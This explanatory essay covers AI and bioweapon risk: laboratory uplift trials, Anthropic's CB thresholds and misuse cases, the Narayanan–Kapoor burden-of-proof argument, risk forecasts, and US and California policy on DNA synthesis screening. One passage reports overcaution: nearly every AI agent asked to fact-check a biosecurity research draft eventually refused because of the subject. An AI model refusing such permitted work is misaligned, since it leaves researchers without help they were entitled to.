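The people without chatbots also worked under different conditions. Hong's internet group had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and YouTube, which both groups in that trial rated as their most helpful resource, while Zhang's had hours. Most of the people answering Zhang's written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no chatbot, which would inflate the ratio.

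Neither trial measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory, or whether a group that divided the work would do better than a beginner alone. The trials also did not test the other things an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining controlled materials without attracting attention. Hong's upper limit of 2.62 applies to a typical laboratory task in that trial and cannot be applied to the probability of an attack.

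Both results were also old when they were published. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions on 22 August 2025 and published 180 days later, about nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. A company that waited for such a trial would have released several newer models in the meantime. It would then have read two papers with conflicting results in one month, and would have needed to decide beforehand whether test answers or laboratory work counted as proof. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size using the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues found more accurate.

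### Tacit knowledge on trial

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, would have predicted this gap between answering questions and doing the work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argued that documents contain only part of the knowledge a weapons programme needs. The rest depends on people who have worked together for years in a well-run organisation, and well-funded programmes with trained scientists have failed because they lacked it.

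Brent and McKelvey, the RAND researchers who argue that current models already increase the risk, want to abandon the presumption that tacit knowledge protects us. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, summarises their reasoning in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). Brent and McKelvey break practical skill into smaller abilities and argue that a model could put guidance for each into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who had no scientific training but used online sources to teach himself to make a bomb. They consider making the bomb more complex than the cell and DNA techniques used with animal viruses.

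Breivik's case supports their claim about tacit knowledge better than their claim about AI. He carried out his attack in 2011, using the internet but no chatbot. If a determined amateur can learn that much from websites, the barrier is lower than many people assumed, but a chatbot also has less to add. His is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and he worked with chemicals, which do not have to be kept alive.

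Hong's trial partly supports both sides. Cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy over repeated transfers, is a classic hands-on skill, yet 55.3% of the novices without chatbots managed it with no teacher. With chatbots, 68.8% did, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The models performed worst on the cloning task, where they gave bad written advice about DNA. So tacit skill was not the only obstacle, and developers can fix bad advice by building better models. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view that combining skills is much harder than learning any one of them. Her argument about organisations remains untested, since everyone in the trial worked alone.

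### Company judgements in 2026 and their critics

By 2026 Anthropic had split its chemical and biological threshold in two. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could substitute for the rare expertise needed to make new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 as one in September. This precaution had been exceptional for Opus 4 but was now routine, and the difficult decisions were now about CB-2.

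Anthropic placed its more powerful Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, according to a copy of its system card, *Claude Fable 5*. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has dealt with this by releasing the model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that Claude Fable, the general-use form, has extra biology safeguards that Mythos lacks. In November Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

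*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised how Anthropic reached it. The decision relied heavily on subjective assessments from possibly fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its biological findings, although it had arranged outside reviews for other risks. By the review's estimate, human competitors on one automated design task had two to ten times the resources given to the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

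Small trials are also noisy. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model in a virology exercise made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people using the even older Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5, or a difference of one error is within the range of chance.

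Written tests have a different weakness, which is that they become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight companies in June 2025 and found that models had quickly reached the top of most public tests, with unclear implications for real danger. Anthropic had set its warning threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test at the expert average, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed before Opus 4 existed. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) agree that many test items no longer distinguish between models. However, they found that recent gains were concentrated in the hard items that researchers think bear most on real risk, so the results that are still informative are not reassuring.

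Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announced a review of hundreds of papers about how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The safeguards also hindered his own work. When he asked AI agents to fact-check his draft, nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, and he finished by hand.

### Five cases from Anthropic's users

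Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provided evidence from actual users. It describes five cases of biological research that Anthropic thought could support weapons development. Two involved work that might make viruses more dangerous to mammals or people, one was a grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system, and two concerned toxins. Anthropic banned accounts in these cases and withheld the names of people, institutions and countries.

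The cases are weaker evidence of intent than the word "misuse" suggests. Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. Much of the research could equally lead to vaccines or painkillers. Several users hid their location or identity, but Anthropic does not offer its service where they were, so a scientist with innocent aims would have had to hide too. It is more suspicious, though not proof of intent, that a military institute was to carry out one project and that a researcher asked for the descriptions of toxins to be kept vague in official progress reports. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

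Uplift is even harder to judge, because nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without Claude. In the influenza case, the classifiers had restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimated that the help was limited and mainly clerical. Opus 5 drafted the immune-evasion grant application in about an hour, which saved time, but a working virologist could have written one without it. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing biological threats closer.

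They also involve a different group from the one the company worried about in 2025. ASL-3 was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were professionals, some of them working on new compounds. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping sophisticated users with dangerous research. That is compatible with its earlier uncertainty about the risk from novices and is not an admission that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

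The classifiers largely allowed the toxin work, as Anthropic had designed them to. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot distinguish a drug developer from a weapons developer when both ask the same technical question, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was uneasy about companies having to make such distinctions. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), he said they were making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

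## The burden of proof and what governments chose

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case that people who want to restrict AI models should first have to prove the danger. Their opponents reply that the proof could be an epidemic. Governments have had to choose policies between these positions, and so far they have treated AI models more leniently than synthetic DNA.

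### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust risk forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy needs better grounds for restricting freedom than a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. Anyone who wants a restrictive rule because of a forecast must therefore justify the probability behind it. An insurer can do so by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike from physics and a record of smaller impacts. Without records or theory, a forecaster has only personal judgement, which gives a sceptic no reason to agree.

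The essay is about human extinction, for which they find neither records nor theory to base a forecast on. Biological risk is somewhat easier to forecast, because there have been a few real attacks and researchers can test some of the steps separately. Even so, forecasts vary enormously. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

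A good track record does not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every very rare risk, yet this barely affects the scores. Under a common scoring method, the average gap is of the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck hides a gap that small until each has made roughly

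1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts.

Someone who predicts elections superbly could therefore overestimate epidemics tenfold without anyone being able to tell.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence falls on those who would restrict freedom, though they support policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, counters that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can check who tends to be right. That works for frequent events, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting those. A harder problem, raised by a reader commenting under their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Their case then has to rest on the principle about freedom, which people who fear an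 epidemic may reasonably weigh differently.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues had already proposed a way to judge open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps, which for biology would look like this:

1. Specify the threat. A novice who wants help with a known virus and a trained biologist who wants to design a new one need separate analyses.
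2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models. Attackers already have the internet and published papers, which were enough for a few novices in the 2025 laboratory trial.
3. List existing defences, such as synthesis screening, controls on dangerous materials, police work and disease surveillance.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk despite those defences. Uplift trials belong here.
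5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Suppliers could check more DNA orders, for example.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can see what would change the conclusion.

Analysts need to choose the baseline in the second step carefully. If it includes closed chatbots, an open-weight model of equal ability seems to add nothing, even though users can remove the open model's safeguards but not those of the closed models. The fourth step is even harder because the laboratory evidence is sparse and covers models from 2025. An analyst who still has no answer at that point needs a default, which the framework does not provide.

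Peppin and colleagues, whose 2024 review Kapoor co-wrote, would put the burden of proof on those who see a danger. They introduce their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, though they also call dismissing the risk "irresponsible". They want researchers to study the whole chain from idea to attack, concentrate on models built for biology, and develop valid tests before governments make testing compulsory. They expect biological design tools to improve slowly and unpredictably, because the training data are expensive and scattered. They treat this as a reason for calm, but it could equally support precaution, because a government that waits may get little warning if progress is hard to predict.

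Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued more broadly in 2024 that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave research and development alone.

### Resilience instead of restriction

By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more weight on whether restrictions would work. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They do not rule such measures out, but they argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

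They think limits on access to AI would bring little benefit relative to these drawbacks. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to delay access by more than a few months would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They challenge supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop.

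They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks whatever their source. For biology, this includes better synthesis screening, tracking of dangerous materials, AI tools that assess new compounds, and trusted experts who look for gaps in these defences.

Most of the essay's evidence comes from cybersecurity, where defenders used the same bug-finding tools as attackers and repaired their systems. This makes resilience look more effective than it would be in biology, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to make and people have to agree to take it. But a biological attacker needs physical materials, which the government can control without regulating AI.

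Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires competent lawmaking and that the US has a poor record of it. They also accept that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. The value of a few extra months depends on how defenders use them, which means that slow progress on resilience strengthens the case for restriction.

### The precautionary reply

Supporters of precaution argue that regulating too late is harder to undo than regulating unnecessarily. A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, though often too slowly, but it cannot reverse an epidemic or recall an open-weight model. Evidence may also arrive too late to guide a release, as it did for the 2025 models.

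The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wants every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, because voluntary screening leaves malicious buyers a way to get harmful sequences. This argument depends on the gap existing and does not require evidence that an attacker has used it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the most detailed attempt to quantify the case for precaution on AI, a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that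 level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

The survey also asked about remedies. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required synthesis screening and AI companies kept their leading models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Together, these measures would remove almost 90% of the increase in risk. The estimate covers all of them combined, so it does not show how much the restrictions on AI would add to screening alone.

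Later events count against both the experts' caution and their alarm. They expected AI progress on the written test to take years longer than it did. But Parry and colleagues report that respondents to the follow-up survey greatly overestimated how much chatbots would help novices in the laboratory. They expected 27% of novices with chatbots to complete the core tasks, and 5.2% did. Virologists' forecast was the least accurate, at 40%. When 65 of the respondents saw the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

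The two surveys' results are also hard to reconcile. The first implied a risk of 1.5% once AI had passed the virology test. The second took place after o3 had passed it, yet the median respondent's starting estimate was 0.3%. Different panels answered slightly different questions, so the results do not necessarily contradict each other, but the fivefold jump looks much less solid as a basis for policy.

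Forecasts still changed with the evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not find in the debate over extinction. The respondents' estimates were much closer together after they had seen the trial result and one another's forecasts. They also said in advance what result would raise their estimates. If a repeat trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

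### How likely and how effective

A forecast alone cannot show whether a rule is worth having. Take an illustrative rule that costs $2 billion a year, including the research it delays, and is meant to guard against a $1 trillion loss. It breaks even when its cost equals the expected loss it prevents:

break-even annual probability = cost ÷ (share of loss prevented × size of loss)

If the rule prevents 20% of the loss, this gives

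$2 billion ÷ (0.20 × $1,000 billion) = 1%

and if it prevents only 2%,

$2 billion ÷ (0.02 × $1,000 billion) = 10%.

Suppose two officials both accept the survey's higher figure of 1.5% a year. One expects the rule to prevent 20% of the loss, saving $3 billion annually, and supports it. The other expects it to prevent 2%, saving $300 million, and opposes it. They disagree about whether attackers would switch to an open-weight model, the point Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize most, and better forecasts of the probability would not resolve that.

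Someone who starts from 0.3% would reject even the more effective version, since it would save only $600 million. But the size of the loss matters as much as its probability. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a scenario in which AI helps attackers with planning and lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza. In that scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion in harm, each year. This implies a loss of nearly $12 trillion per epidemic. A $2 billion rule would then pay for itself by preventing 2% of the added harm. The weak point is the assumption about graduates, since no published trial has shown an effect like it.

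Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any rule. Their objection is strongest against expensive rules, because a cheap measure can be justified with such modest assumptions that people with very different forecasts all accept it.

### Washington leaves open-weight models alone

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Order 14110, asked for advice on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, responded in July 2024 and recommended no restrictions for the time being. It applied the marginal-risk approach and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government gather and evaluate evidence, and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access.

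NTIA's approach combined the evidence-first rule with a monitoring programme. It left the thresholds for action to later work, so no particular finding, such as a doubling of novices' success in a laboratory, would have required anyone to do more.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and told the Commerce Department to evaluate leading systems for national security risks, including biological ones. The administration has continued to prefer monitoring. Its July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research also calls for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

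### California's veto and its sequel

California's legislature chose precaution in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties from a biological weapon. Several members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, arguing that developers could not completely control what users did with their products and warning about the effect on open-source software (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024).

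Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, but also said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A trajectory is a trend, so on its face this standard would allow the kind of evidence that supporters of precaution rely on. Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This criticism was sound for biology. Peppin and colleagues note that biological design tools need much less computing power than general chatbots, which makes thresholds based on computing power impractical for them.

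Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report took a middle position, advising lawmakers to consider modelling and past experience as well as harm that had already occurred. It recommended disclosure, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not let the state block a model's release.

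SB 53 requires companies to disclose their assessments before anyone has proved harm, but it waits for evidence before imposing restrictions. The disclosures give lawmakers better grounds for deciding whether to go further, though the law sets no level of uplift at which they must do so.

### Synthesis screening

Both sides of the argument about AI support synthesis screening, which is much older than chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that after researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, suppliers responded with voluntary checks. Executive Order 14110 made screening part of AI policy by calling for federal standards. Under the resulting framework of April 2024, scientists with federal life-sciences funding were to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that met those standards,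 according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

In voluntary commitments published in March 2024, researchers who build AI tools for protein design similarly promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In effect, they proposed to control the step where a digital design becomes a physical substance. They did not promise to stop publishing their tools. David Baker, a leading protein designer who signed the commitments, later joined a campaign to make screening compulsory.

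The federal rules then stalled. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Two months later the AI Action Plan backed mandatory screening for federally funded institutions and called for real enforcement, but the replacement did not appear until 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, using software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also verify customers and report suspicious orders. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block jobs that the software has not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

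The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and binds only recipients of federal money. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. California enacted its own measure on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). Two bipartisan bills in Congress would broaden screening, but they will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

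In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Kapoor, Meta's chief AI officer, and the heads of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also signed. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), calls the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" and says support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

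Mandatory screening is nevertheless precautionary. It acts on anticipated harm and burdens suppliers who have hurt nobody, two of the features that Kapoor and Narayanan say call for a stronger justification. Its low cost helps to justify it. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on an assumed probability of attack, so it is open to the same doubts as other forecasts, but screening would still roughly pay for itself if the benefits were 70% smaller.

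Neither the 2024 framework nor its replacement made screening conditional on proof that AI gives attackers uplift. The new policy calls for a review at least every four years.
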